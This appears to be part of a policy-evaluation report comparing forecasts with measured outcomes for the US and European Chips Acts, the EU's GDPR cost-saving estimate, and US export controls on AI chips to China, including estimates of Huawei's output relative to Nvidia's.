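An extreme case is the display-screen factory that the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised Wisconsin in 2017. Foxconn said it would invest $10 billion and employ 13,000 people, and the state offered about $3 billion, or roughly $230,000 per job. Most of those jobs were never created, and in 2021 the two sides cut the deal to 1,454 jobs and no more than $80 million in state tax credits. Wisconsin avoided paying most of the $3 billion because it had tied the credits to hiring and investment, but local governments had already spent heavily on land and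 roads.

### Two comparisons of counties

In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025) made the first detailed estimate of how many jobs the law created. Data on individual companies were not yet available, so they used quarterly employment records for American counties from 2015 to early 2025.

They made two difference-in-differences comparisons. The first compares 149 counties that already had a chip facility of some kind with 752 that had other high-tech employers but no chip facility. The 752 counties received little of the money, but they differ from the chip counties in size and industry. The second compares 83 counties that had a chip factory with 66 that had only other chip facilities, such as design offices. The 66 counties are more similar to the ones with factories, but they may have gained from the law's research funds and tax credit.

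To make parallel trends more likely, the researchers gave more weight to the comparison counties whose earlier employment trends best matched those of the affected counties.

| | Any chip facility, against other high-tech counties | Chip factory, against other chip facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chip jobs added per affected county | 110 (12.7%) | 180 (11.8%) |
| Affected counties | 149 | 83 |
| Chip jobs added nationally | 16,390 | 14,940 |
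| 95 percent confidence interval, nationally | 6,000 to 27,000 | 6,000 to 23,000 |
| Construction jobs added per affected county | 136 | 203 |
| Jobs added nationally in construction and supply | 30,694 | 15,106 |

The national totals are the county estimates multiplied by the number of affected counties, and the intervals are calculated from the standard errors. The last row is less certain than the rest. Most of those jobs are in construction and may end when the building work does, and the estimates for suppliers are positive in one comparison and negative in the other.

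Erten and colleagues found no reliable effect on total employment or output in the affected counties, but this does not rule out the 5.7 supporting jobs per chip job. Even if each of the 110 chip jobs had brought that many, the county would have gained only about 740 jobs, too few to detect where average employment is about 300,000.

### Jobs that came before the law

US employment in chip manufacturing was steady at about 185,000 until May 2021, rose to about 203,000 by August 2022, and then levelled off. Nearly all of the increase came before President Biden signed the Chips Act, and more than two years before the government finalised the first large awards.

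Erten and colleagues attribute this to a precursor bill, the United States Innovation and Competition Act, which the Senate passed by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021. American chip manufacturers' share prices jumped relative to the market the day after a senator filed the bill in May. In July, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced at an event with that senator and the commerce secretary that it would expand a New York factory and hire about 1,000 people. Companies could add staff quickly at existing factories, while new ones take years to open.

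Anticipation effects, the changes people make because they expect a policy, can mislead an evaluator who uses the date of the law as the starting point. Someone who compared chip employment just before August 2022 with employment in the following year would have found almost no growth and concluded that the subsidies did nothing.

But an earlier starting date is also open to abuse, because a researcher could pick the moment when employment happened to rise. At the conference where the three economists presented their work, Justin Wolfers objected that many applied researchers would treat an effect that appears before its policy as a failed test. The share prices are the best answer to his objection, because investors reacted to the bill on a date that the researchers could not have picked from the employment figures.

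### The missing intercept

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the changes in two groups, so it leaves out any effect the law had on both. If the law added 110 jobs to each chip county and 10 to each comparison county, the estimate would be 100. Economists call this the missing intercept, because the shared change goes into the part of the equation that is common to all counties. The estimate can instead be too high if the law drew workers from comparison counties to chip counties.

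Erten and colleagues argue that both errors are small. The comparison counties in their first design averaged only about three chip workers each in 2015, so they had few to lose. The spending was also too small relative to the American economy to shift interest rates, a change that would have affected every county. As a check, they note that national chip employment rose by about 18,000, close to both of their totals.

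In a comment published with the article, the Harvard economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich showed that this defence has a drawback. The comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers in total, so subtracting the change in their chip employment made almost no difference. The estimate is in effect a before-and-after comparison of average chip employment in the affected counties. It would match the national rise almost automatically, so the match does little to confirm it.

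Chodorow-Reich used a better comparison, between chip manufacturing and other high-tech industries nationwide, weighted to match the chip industry's earlier trend. After May 2021, employment grew faster in chip manufacturing than in the other industries. The law may not have caused the faster growth, because a worldwide chip shortage gave manufacturers another reason to hire.

Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, about five months before hiring picked up. They also point to Canada, where employment in a similar industry only recovered to its pre-pandemic level. But the Canadian industry has fewer than 20,000 workers, compared with about 70,000 in Germany. Chodorow-Reich found that German employment moved much like American employment once he removed the jumps that occur when statisticians reclassify factories. German employment was flat in 2019 and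 2020, rose from the spring of 2021 through 2022, and fell in 2024.

He was not certain that removing the jumps is correct, so the German figures are inconclusive, but they make it likely that some of the 15,000 to 16,000 jobs would have appeared without the law. Companies may also have decided to expand because of the shortage and chosen to do it in the United States because of the expected subsidies.

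Other features of the data could make the estimate too low. It misses new factories in counties that had no chip facility before. Government statisticians withhold figures for counties with only a few employers, which had about a quarter of chip workers in May 2021, and the researchers entered zeros for them. Dropping those counties instead produced a larger estimated effect.

### Below forecast or above expectations

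The estimated gain of 15,000 to 16,000 jobs is 36 to 39 percent of the 42,000 forecast. Erten and colleagues note this shortfall, but they also write that the gain seems larger than many people expected, because chip factories use a lot of machinery and relatively few workers, and because many lawmakers cared more about secure supplies than about jobs.

In *Study shows CHIPS Act created many more semiconductor jobs than expected* (2026), Columbia's Center for Political Economy reported only the favourable half of this. The centre, which helped fund the research, quoted a total of 42,465 to 54,385 jobs from a summary of the working paper, but the published article gives a total of 30,000 to 45,000.

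The bottom of the centre's range is almost the same as the industry's forecast of 42,000 jobs, but this does not show that the forecast came true, because the range includes construction workers and suppliers and the 42,000 does not. The industry forecast 280,000 jobs of all kinds, although that figure also includes jobs created when workers spend their wages, which Erten and colleagues did not estimate nationally. A result can be called "more than expected" only if there is a stated expectation to compare it with, and the only published forecast in this dispute is the industry's.

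The measured job gain is low, at 0.36 to 0.39 of the Oxford Economics forecast, but this ratio is not yet a realisation rate because the two figures cover different jobs. Oxford Economics predicted jobs in ten new factories by 2027, while the jobs that Erten and colleagues measured were mostly at companies' existing sites, and most had appeared by 2022. The forecast also counts the staff of companies that design chips without making them, about 92,000 people in 2020, whom Erten and colleagues' main estimate leaves out.

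### Why the American result is provisional

By July 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. According to GAO, the companies had reported reaching 24 of the 161 milestones on which the awards depend, and one project, a factory in Arizona for the most advanced logic chips, was complete. The last milestone is due in October 2033.

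Intel won the largest grants, $7.9 billion for six projects. When it announced two factories in Ohio in January 2022, it expected to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it said that the first would start in 2030 or 2031. The industry's forecast is for 2027, by which time the Ohio site can contribute construction jobs but no production jobs.

Existing jobs may also disappear. Intel announced in August 2024 that it would cut 15,000 jobs. The Yale economist Pinelopi Goldberg, also commenting on the article, noted that national chip employment had lost almost all of its gain by February 2025. If that continues, the law will have caused a temporary rise in early hiring but no lasting increase in jobs until the new factories open. Joseph Stiglitz suggested that some companies may have laid off workers because they feared the next administration would withdraw the awards, which would be an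 anticipation effect that lowered employment instead of raising it.

The policy has also changed since then. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit to 35 percent, starting in 2026, and in August the government amended Intel's awards as it took a 10 percent stake in the company. Even a precise count of jobs in 2027 will therefore reflect a different programme from the one in the forecast.

Goldberg argued that jobs are the wrong test of the law, since it was mainly meant to make the country less dependent on Asian factories. The Commerce Department estimates that the funded projects will raise the American share of the world's most advanced logic chip production from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. Washington has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so American and Chinese output in 2030 will depend on more than the subsidies.

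### Europe's 20 percent

In 2021 the European Commission set a 2030 target for Europe to make 20 percent of the world's cutting-edge semiconductors by value. It proposed the Chips Act in February 2022, after a chip shortage had cut German car production to its lowest level since 1975. *The European Chips Act*, Lotito's appraisal for the European Parliament's research service, notes that the proposal came without a full impact assessment.

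The Commission therefore set the 20 percent target before anyone had worked out what the law's measures could achieve. Europe's share was about 10 percent and the market was expected to double by 2030, so Europe would have had to quadruple its output to reach the target. Like the cellulosic fuel volumes, the figure was a target that became easy to mistake for a forecast.

In July 2024, two years after proposing the law, the Commission forecast that the EU's share of the semiconductor value chain would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030, according to a 2025 report by the European Court of Auditors. That increase would close less than a fifth of the gap to the target.

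The European Commission's evaluation of the law, in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), is even less encouraging. It cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that manufacturing capacity in the EU will grow by more than 38 percent by 2030. Capacity elsewhere will grow about as fast, so Europe's share will stay at around 8 percent. Its share of revenue may even fall, because most of the new European factories will make older, cheaper types of chip.

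These percentages measure different things, and the drop from 20 to 11.7 to 8 is not a single forecast getting worse.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 20% by 2030 | Target for the share of the world's cutting-edge chip output, by value |
| 11.7% by 2030 | Forecast share of revenue across the stages of the semiconductor value chain |
| About 8% by 2030 | Forecast share of the world's manufacturing capacity |
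| 9% around 2021 | Share of world production by companies with headquarters in the EU |
| About 4% before the Act | Share of the industry's capital spending worldwide |

Europe's progress toward its 20 percent target depends on what is counted. A Taiwanese-owned factory in Dresden adds to Europe's capacity but not to the output of European companies, while a Dutch firm that sells chip-making machines adds to Europe's share of the value chain but not to its capacity. In its evaluation, the Commission blurred the target by describing the 20 percent as a share of the whole semiconductor market and dropping the condition that the chips be cutting-edge.

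The EU is far from 20 percent by any of these measures, but the law may have helped keep its share constant. If European capacity had stayed flat while the rest of the world's grew by 38 percent, Europe's share would have fallen from 8 percent to about 6. The law could therefore account for up to two percentage points of Europe's share, if none of the new factories would have existed without it.

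Europe's main hope of making the most advanced chips was another Intel project, in Magdeburg, Germany. Intel announced the factory in March 2022, and Germany offered €10 billion towards it. Intel paused the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a related plant in Poland. The company was losing money and had no committed customers for the chips. The evaluation cites an estimate that building and equipping a factory costs 45 percent more in the EU than in Taiwan.

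### What the evaluation credits to the European law

The Commission's strongest claim is that the Act has "catalysed" more than €80 billion in announced or planned investment. About €32 billion of that is for eleven factory projects for which the Commission has approved national subsidies, and more than €20 billion is for a joint research programme that several governments support. About €25 billion more is for projects that companies have announced or are still preparing. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), by the industry association AENEAS, credits the Act with more than €52 billion, which matches the sum of the first two items.

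There is good reason to think the Act caused some of this. Before it, EU rules largely prevented governments from subsidising chip factories outside poorer regions. The Commission considers public money essential to the largest project, a factory in Dresden costing more than €10 billion. A venture between the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which leads it, and three European companies will start production there in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029.

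The European Commission credits the European Chips Act with the full value of every project, which is like crediting the US Act with all 70,000 American jobs. The Commission has no comparison group and no estimate of what share of the investment depended on the Act. Several of the companies, including Infineon, STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, had already built or expanded European factories with help from an earlier subsidy programme.

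The evaluation also says investment is five times higher than before, at an average of €8.5 billion a year, but it puts the earlier average at €2.1 billion, which makes the increase fourfold. The comparison is also uneven, because the earlier figure covers private money that companies had invested, while the later one includes subsidies and money companies have only promised.

The other effects are mostly things that the Act set up, including advice centres in every member state and five pilot lines with €3.7 billion of public funding, where companies and researchers can test new manufacturing methods. A new board of national governments now shares information about shortages. An investment scheme has put €116 million into 31 young companies, but Lotito notes that nobody compared them with applicants that the scheme turned down. In a public consultation, 89 percent of respondents said the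 research part of the Act was meeting its objectives, although only 13 percent said it was doing so fully.

The evaluation covers barely two years, and most of the factories had not begun production. The Commission describes the evaluation's limitations as "rather marginal". Lotito disagrees, because two years is too short to measure output, dependence on imports or competitiveness. He also objects that the Commission made up for the missing data partly with stakeholders' expectations and with modelling for its next law. The Commission published the evaluation on 3 June 2026 together with its proposal for that law, a second Chips Act, which did come with an impact assessment.

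## The EU data protection regulation: promised savings and measured effects

The European Commission set its 20 percent target for chips without estimating what its law could achieve, but it did make an estimate for an earlier law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It projected that a single set of privacy rules would save businesses €2.3 billion a year. The estimate covered only paperwork, although the law's main purpose is to protect a right. Researchers have since mostly measured other things, such as profits and the number of apps on sale, so their results cannot confirm or refute the Commission's figure.

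The GDPR controls how organisations use information about identifiable people. Websites need a visitor's consent before sharing their data with other companies, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU adopted the law in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had turned into its own law.

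### How the Commission reached 2.3 billion euros

Differences between national laws cost money. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) gives the example of a retail chain with shops in 15 member states, ten of which require the shops to notify the national data protection authority of how they use customers' data. Legal advice and fees for these notifications would cost the chain €12,475.

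Officials estimated the cost for the whole EU with the Standard Cost Model, which the Commission later applied to the EU's AI Act. The model multiplies the time a task takes by an hourly rate, the number of firms and how often they repeat the task. Officials concluded from a survey of 383 smaller companies that the old rules imposed costs on 42 percent of EU companies, or 8.8 million. Another survey had found that 21 percent of retailers sold to consumers in other member states. Officials applied that share to all 8.8 million companies and assumed that half of these exporters also had a branch, agent or other establishment abroad, which left about 926,000 firms.

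Each of these firms would spend €5,000 on every additional country: €2,500 on lawyers, €2,000 on translation and €500 on clerical work. Officials assumed changes in technology would make firms repeat this work every five years, so the annual cost was €1,000 per country.

| Other member states where the firm is established | Firms | States counted per firm | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88,217 | 1 | €88m |
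| Two or three | 264,649 | 2 | €529m |
| Four or more | 573,407 | 4 | €2,294m |
| Total | about 926,000 | | €2,911m |

The Commission assumed that a single law would remove this entire cost. It then added the saving from abolishing most notifications and subtracted the cost of new duties. The assessment does not show this calculation in one place, but its inputs give the following result.

| Change | Calculation | Effect per year |
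|---|---|---|
| One law instead of many | As above | +€2,911m |
| No general duty to notify authorities | 650,000 notifications at €200 | +€130m |
| Clearer information for individuals | 8.8m firms at €100, spread over five years | −€176m |
| Records to demonstrate compliance | 8.8m firms at €200, every three years | −€588m |
| Reports of data breaches | 1,000 more reports at €20,000 | −€20m |
| Net saving | | about €2,260m |

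An annex to the assessment gives a net saving of only €1.56 billion. The difference seems to come from the cost of informing individuals, which the annex treats as a one-off and charges to a single year instead of spreading it over five. This lowers the saving by about €700 million.

Almost four fifths of the saving from a single law depends on the 573,000 firms with establishments in at least four other countries. The EU had only about 40,000 companies with more than 250 employees, so nearly all of the 573,000 would have to be small or medium-sized. Some small firms have agents abroad, and regulators counted even a single agent as an establishment, but the Commission had no data on how many exporters had one. If the share was one in ten instead of one in two, the saving from a single law falls to about €580 million, slightly less than the new duties cost.

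The projected saving on translation is also doubtful. A company that sells in Poland and Portugal still has to explain its privacy policy in Polish and Portuguese, even if the two countries have the same law. Excluding translation reduces the total saving by almost €1.2 billion. The GDPR also left some choices to national governments, such as the age between 13 and 16 at which children can consent to online services, so legal differences remain.

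### What the estimate left out

The Commission counted only the cost to companies of giving information to authorities and individuals. It said other compliance costs were outside the scope of the calculation, so €2.3 billion is not the law's net benefit to business.

One omitted cost was the data protection officer, an employee or adviser who checks that an organisation follows the rules. The Commission proposed to require one at every company with more than 250 employees. At €80,000 a year each, 40,000 officers would cost €3.2 billion, more than the projected saving. The Commission reduced this to €320 million by assuming that 90 percent of large companies already had someone doing the job, though it said only that it was reasonable to assume "a majority" did. If 60 percent did, the cost would be €1.3 billion.

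The law that passed also dropped the 250-employee threshold. It instead required an officer at public bodies and at organisations whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The €320 million estimate was therefore for a rule that never took effect.

The Commission also estimated that a data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before risky uses of data, would cost €14,000 if small, €34,500 if medium and €149,000 if large. It did not estimate how many companies would need one. About 160,000 small assessments a year, or one for every 55 affected companies, would cost as much as the projected saving.

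The Commission expected the new rules on consent to add no significant cost, because companies already had to show that people had agreed. This accounts for the cost of keeping records but not the revenue a company loses when people refuse. The Commission gave no figures for the effects on innovation and competition, and described them mostly as gains. It expected people to buy more online if they trusted companies with their data, and European firms to lead the market for privacy technology.

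The British Ministry of Justice complained at the time that the European Commission had not properly quantified the costs to business and might have overstated the benefit of a single law, according to Out-Law's *Data protection reforms underestimate costs for business, says Government*. In November 2012 the ministry published its own assessment and said the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits, according to Hunton's *UK concerned about economic impact of European data protection reform proposals*. The European Parliament's industry committee also commissioned *Data Protection Review* (2012), a rapid study of the effects on innovation and competitiveness.

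The Commission estimated that telecoms companies already reported 3,000 data breaches a year and that requiring every industry to report them would add 1,000. In the year from January 2020, authorities recorded 121,165 reports, about 30 times the expected 4,000. At the Commission's estimate of €20,000 each, those reports would cost €2.4 billion, more than the whole projected saving. That estimate is probably far too high for a typical breach, since 11 of the 12 small firms that gave a figure in the Commission's survey had spent €2,000 or less on informing the people affected. At €2,000 each, the reports would cost about €240 million, still twelve times the €20 million projected for the 1,000 extra reports.

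### The effect on profits

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), a University of Oxford working paper, estimated that the GDPR cut profits by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent at companies exposed to it. This is the most widely quoted measurement of the regulation's effects. The bank Citi funded the research.

The law applies to any company that targets people in the EU, wherever it is based. The researchers therefore measured a company's exposure as the share of output that its industry in its country sold to the EU in 2010. They tested whether profits fell more after 2018 in more exposed industries. This difference-in-differences method, in which companies are affected to different degrees, fails if another event after 2018, such as Brexit, hit companies that depended on the EU market.

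The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), also funded by Citi, deals with this problem more thoroughly. It counts only sales to consumers, because the GDPR covers personal data and not ordinary trade between businesses. It adjusts for changes in EU demand and excludes EU-based companies, whose results are hard to separate from the state of the EU economy. The final sample covers 276,638 companies in 31 countries.

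| | Working paper, 2022 | Published article, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, all companies | −8% | No significant effect |
| Sales, all companies | −2% | No significant effect |
| Profits, technology companies | Small firms lost almost twice the average; no significant effect on large ones | −2.1% |
| Sales, technology companies | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the regulation was associated with 2.1 percent lower profits. Exposed technology companies also had higher one-off expenses and wage bills, which is consistent with compliance costs reducing profits. Profits began to fall in 2017, before the law was enforced, as they would if companies were preparing for it. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that the law caused the fall.

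They suggest that the effect was temporary, because it is not statistically significant from 2019 onward. But their data contain only about half the usual number of observations for 2019 and almost none for 2020, so a lasting effect could have gone undetected.

The published estimate deserves more weight than the 8 percent, but it does not measure how much of the Commission's projected saving materialised, because the Commission forecast a saving for companies established in several EU countries, while the main estimate covers companies based outside the EU. A check on EU companies alone also found lower profits and unchanged sales, but Frey and Presidente consider that comparison less reliable. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper from the French data protection authority, mistakenly describes the 2.1 percent as the decline among technology firms in the EU.

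### Apps, concentration and identity theft

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. CNIL objects that the study partly measures what Google did. A store that removes apps or tightens its rules can cause exits that the law did not require. If Google acted because of the GDPR, some of those exits are still an effect of the law, but the study cannot show how many would have happened under a different store owner.

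Garrett Johnson, an economist at Boston University, and two colleagues studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the market 17 percent more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising.

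CNIL accepts that the law tends to favour large companies, which have more money and staff for compliance. In *The economic impact of GDPR, 5 years on*, it proposes being stricter with them, in proportion to the risks they pose. Frey told Tech Monitor that the largest technology companies were also better at getting customers' consent and had lobbied heavily while the EU was writing the law.

Data on web traffic and online sales can also mislead, because people who refuse consent disappear from the records. A website can therefore seem to have lost visitors who still come but are no longer counted. Frey and Presidente report that a study of about 1,500 companies found that the GDPR had reduced their online revenue by only 0.6 percent.

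*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a wider review, concludes that most studies have found harm to companies. A later version (Johnson, 2024) adds that venture capital funding for technology companies fell, especially for those that depended on data. But many of these studies concern online advertising, where companies rely on personal data far more than manufacturers or restaurants do, so applying their results to the whole economy would exaggerate the harm.

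The main estimate of a benefit comes from CNIL, which calculated in 2025 that the GDPR had prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of losses from identity theft in the EU. CNIL reasoned that companies protect data better if they have to tell people about a breach. The Commission had counted the duty to report breaches only as a cost, of €20 million a year. CNIL's estimate depends on how much of the fall in identity theft it attributes to the law, and CNIL has an interest in the result because it enforces the law in France. The estimate also covers only one of the harms that the GDPR is meant to prevent.

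### Why the results do not add up to a verdict

The saving on paperwork, the identity theft avoided and the lost profits are hard to combine into a net figure, because the studies cover different companies and periods and some of their results overlap. If a company spends more on security, for example, its profits fall and identity theft may fall too. The number of apps in a store has no obvious value in euros. None of these studies measured what companies now spend on adapting to each country's rules, the cost that the Commission promised to remove.

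The larger problem is that the law was mainly meant to protect a fundamental right under the EU treaties and give people more control over their data, not to save money. In its comparison of policy options, the Commission estimated the savings from cutting red tape in euros but rated the effect on fundamental rights only with a row of plus signs. The effect with a euro figure then became the law's advertised benefit. By January 2016 the Commission was promising businesses "benefits" of €2.3 billion a year in a factsheet, according to Körner's *Benefits of the GDPR* (2023).

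In September 2023, Moritz Körner, a liberal member of the European Parliament, cited the factsheet in a written question asking the European Commission how large the yearly benefit to European businesses had actually been. An answer would require an estimate of what companies would have spent if the national laws had continued. The Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR drew on public consultation, meetings with interested groups, reports from data protection authorities and its own monitoring. These sources can show which rules companies find difficult, but they cannot provide that estimate.

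The law's main purpose may still be measurable. The Commission's 2012 assessment provides some baselines. Fewer than four in ten Europeans trusted shops, phone companies and internet companies to protect their data. Only 27 percent of the small firms surveyed always gave people the information that the old law required, and 54 percent had never received a request from someone to see their own data. Asking the same questions again would show whether people had gained more control, although an evaluator would have to separate the law's effect from other changes. Johnson reports some objective improvements in privacy, and CNIL cites a study in which people became more selective about sharing data after the GDPR.

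Some people would object to putting a price on a fundamental right. CNIL answers that companies have rights too, such as the freedom to run a business, and that governments need economic evidence to balance them against people's right to privacy. This is a good reason to measure the costs, but a law that protects a right can be worthwhile even if it saves businesses nothing.

### Proposals for better assessments

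In January 2025 the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research centre, published a review of the Commission's advance assessments of three digital laws. In *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025) concluded that the Commission had "significantly underestimated" the cost of complying with the GDPR, especially for smaller companies. They also criticised its economic analysis of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest ones. Amazon, Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have to obey these laws, supported the project. So did public bodies, and CERRE says its sponsors bear no responsibility for the findings.

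The criticism of the GDPR estimate is fair, but the Commission chose not to count the largest costs rather than underestimating them. A better estimate of the same paperwork would still have left them out. Bassini and colleagues recommend that officials explain how each rule is supposed to change companies' behaviour and how that change will help users. Where a precise number would mislead, they prefer an order of magnitude. Following this advice, the Commission could have said that a single law might save companies between nothing and a few billion euros a year.

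They also want the public to comment on a draft assessment before the Commission's internal review board judges it. If Parliament or the member states substantially change a proposal, the institution that wants the change should assess its effects. Such an assessment would have produced a new estimate when the rule on data protection officers changed.

CNIL's concept paper, written for an academic conference in May 2025, says that a proper ex post evaluation requires a credible counterfactual and a law that has had time to take full effect. A control group is hard to find because companies outside the EU also follow the GDPR, and other countries have copied it. CNIL suggests combining studies of different industries and considers it impossible for now to estimate the effect on the whole EU economy.

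The evaluation would also have to measure how far companies obey the law. Compliance can be both very expensive and widely neglected in the same country, although CNIL argues that it cannot. Careful companies may spend heavily while others ignore the rules, or companies may spend money on documents that do little to protect anyone's data. An evaluator would need to know which of these had happened, because low spending could otherwise be mistaken for a sign that the law is efficient, as it was with some American workplace rules.

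CNIL suggests valuing the benefit to individuals through surveys of what people would pay for more control over their data, and through field experiments, because people's answers may differ from what they do. One British survey put the amount at £1.1 billion a year for UK consumers. Adding the benefit to individuals to the net effect on companies would give an overall balance, but CNIL says researchers are still a long way from that. It also wants independent and impartial bodies to do the work. The Commission and CNIL would both find that condition hard to meet, because the Commission proposed the GDPR and CNIL enforces it.

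## US controls on chip exports to China: forecasts of an AI lead

The United States has tightened or loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China almost every year since October 2022, which makes it harder to compare companies before and after the controls than before and after the GDPR, whose basic rules have stayed the same since 2018. Supporters forecast that the controls would widen America's lead in computing power, while critics forecast that they would push China to make its own chips sooner and cost American companies their sales there. Few of these forecasts included numbers, and those that did were mainly about how many chips Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make. By late 2026 the supporters had been right about the gap in computing power and the critics about sales in China. How much the controls have slowed Chinese AI remains unknown.

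Developers train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and restricted the tools China would need to make such chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had already blocked the sale of its most advanced chip-printing machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The US also subsidises domestic chipmaking through the Chips Act.

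### The forecasts

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, helped design the controls as an official. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), he describes their goal as maximising America's advantage by making it harder for China to develop or run AI at scale. The goal did not specify how large the advantage should be or when it should be reached. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), officials were relying on scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI models to improve when trained with more computing power.

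Later forecasts mostly accompanied policy changes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip sales across most of the world. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts the analyst Timothy B. Lee's warning about the rule. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) opposed broad bans on chips but supported controls on chipmaking tools. Nvidia made a forecast in a report to the US government that The Wire China obtained. The most recent forecast in the table comes from Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

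| Date | Policy at issue | Forecast or claim | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First ban on advanced AI chips | Officials: the controls will maximise the American advantage | None |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule | Lee: countries that face quotas will turn to Chinese chips | None |
| May 2025 | Ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier rules | ITIF: the controls are hastening China's rise | None |
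| June 2025 | Existing controls | Howard Lutnick, US commerce secretary: China can make few AI chips | 200,000 in 2025 |
| 2025 | Nvidia's request to sell in China | Nvidia: Huawei's sales will soar if Nvidia stays shut out | 1 million chips in 2025 |
| December 2025 | Approval of the more powerful H200 | McGuire: Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia | 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
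| December 2025 | Approval of the H200 | Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser: America is giving away its advantage | None |
| April 2026 | Bills to tighten enforcement | Chatham House: controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop Chinese AI | None |

The forecasts without numbers are almost impossible to score. Chatham House's would be correct whether the controls delayed Chinese AI by five years or had no effect. Sullivan's reaction, which Brookings quotes in an article defending the H200 decision, gave only the direction of the effect. Lee's warning may have been sound, but nobody can test it because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

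### Huawei's output

McGuire's forecast is the most useful in the table because anyone can check it each year. He multiplied the number of chips he expected Huawei and Nvidia to make by the performance of each chip. The figures of 5, 4 and 2 percent come from a scenario deliberately generous to Huawei, in which it makes twice as many chips as in his median case. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027.

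The research institute Epoch AI has since made its own estimates. Somala and Bye (2026) summarise them in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, and most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's full report.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, McGuire's high case | 0.8m | 2.0m | 4.0m |
| Huawei chips, McGuire's median case | 0.4m | 1.0m | 2.0m |
| Huawei chips, Epoch AI | 0.8m | 1.5m | – |
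| Nvidia chips, McGuire | 4.5m | 6.75m | 10.1m |
| Nvidia chips, Epoch AI | 4.5m | 5.9m | – |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, McGuire's high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, Epoch AI | – | Under 4% | – |

McGuire published the 2025 figure in December of that year, so it was hardly a forecast. The first real test is 2026. Epoch AI measures chip production in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which would put Huawei's output at 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Using the high end of its confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that to 6 percent.

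McGuire's 4 percent was therefore about right. Huawei is making a quarter fewer chips than in his high case, but Nvidia is also making about an eighth fewer than he assumed, so the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. Huawei is making 50 percent more chips than in his median case, and in 2025 it made as many as in the scenario he had called very aggressive.

Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, published before the year was over and based on how many chips Huawei could build from the memory available to it. Shipments provide a partial check. According to the market research firm IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship about 930,000 more in China in the second half, or sell some abroad.

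Lutnick's forecast that Huawei would make 200,000 chips in 2025 was a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of what it made, and Nvidia's forecast of 1 million was 25 percent above that estimate. Each error suited the forecaster, since Lutnick's department ran the controls and Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China. Lutnick may have been closer if he meant only chips that China made without foreign parts, because a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

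Nvidia also told officials in its report that Huawei had the flexibility to meet global demand for AI chips. In the first quarter of 2026, Huawei made 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide, or about 3 percent after adjusting for its chips' lower performance.

Forecasts based on a single input did badly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If all of it went to Huawei's designs, it would be enough for tens of millions of processors a year. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI considers this memory the main limit on Huawei's output.

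McGuire compared only two companies, leaving out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and American ones, such as Google. He argued that including them would make the American lead larger. He also left out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, so the ratio measures how much Huawei can make, not how much computing power Chinese developers have.

### Nvidia's sales in China

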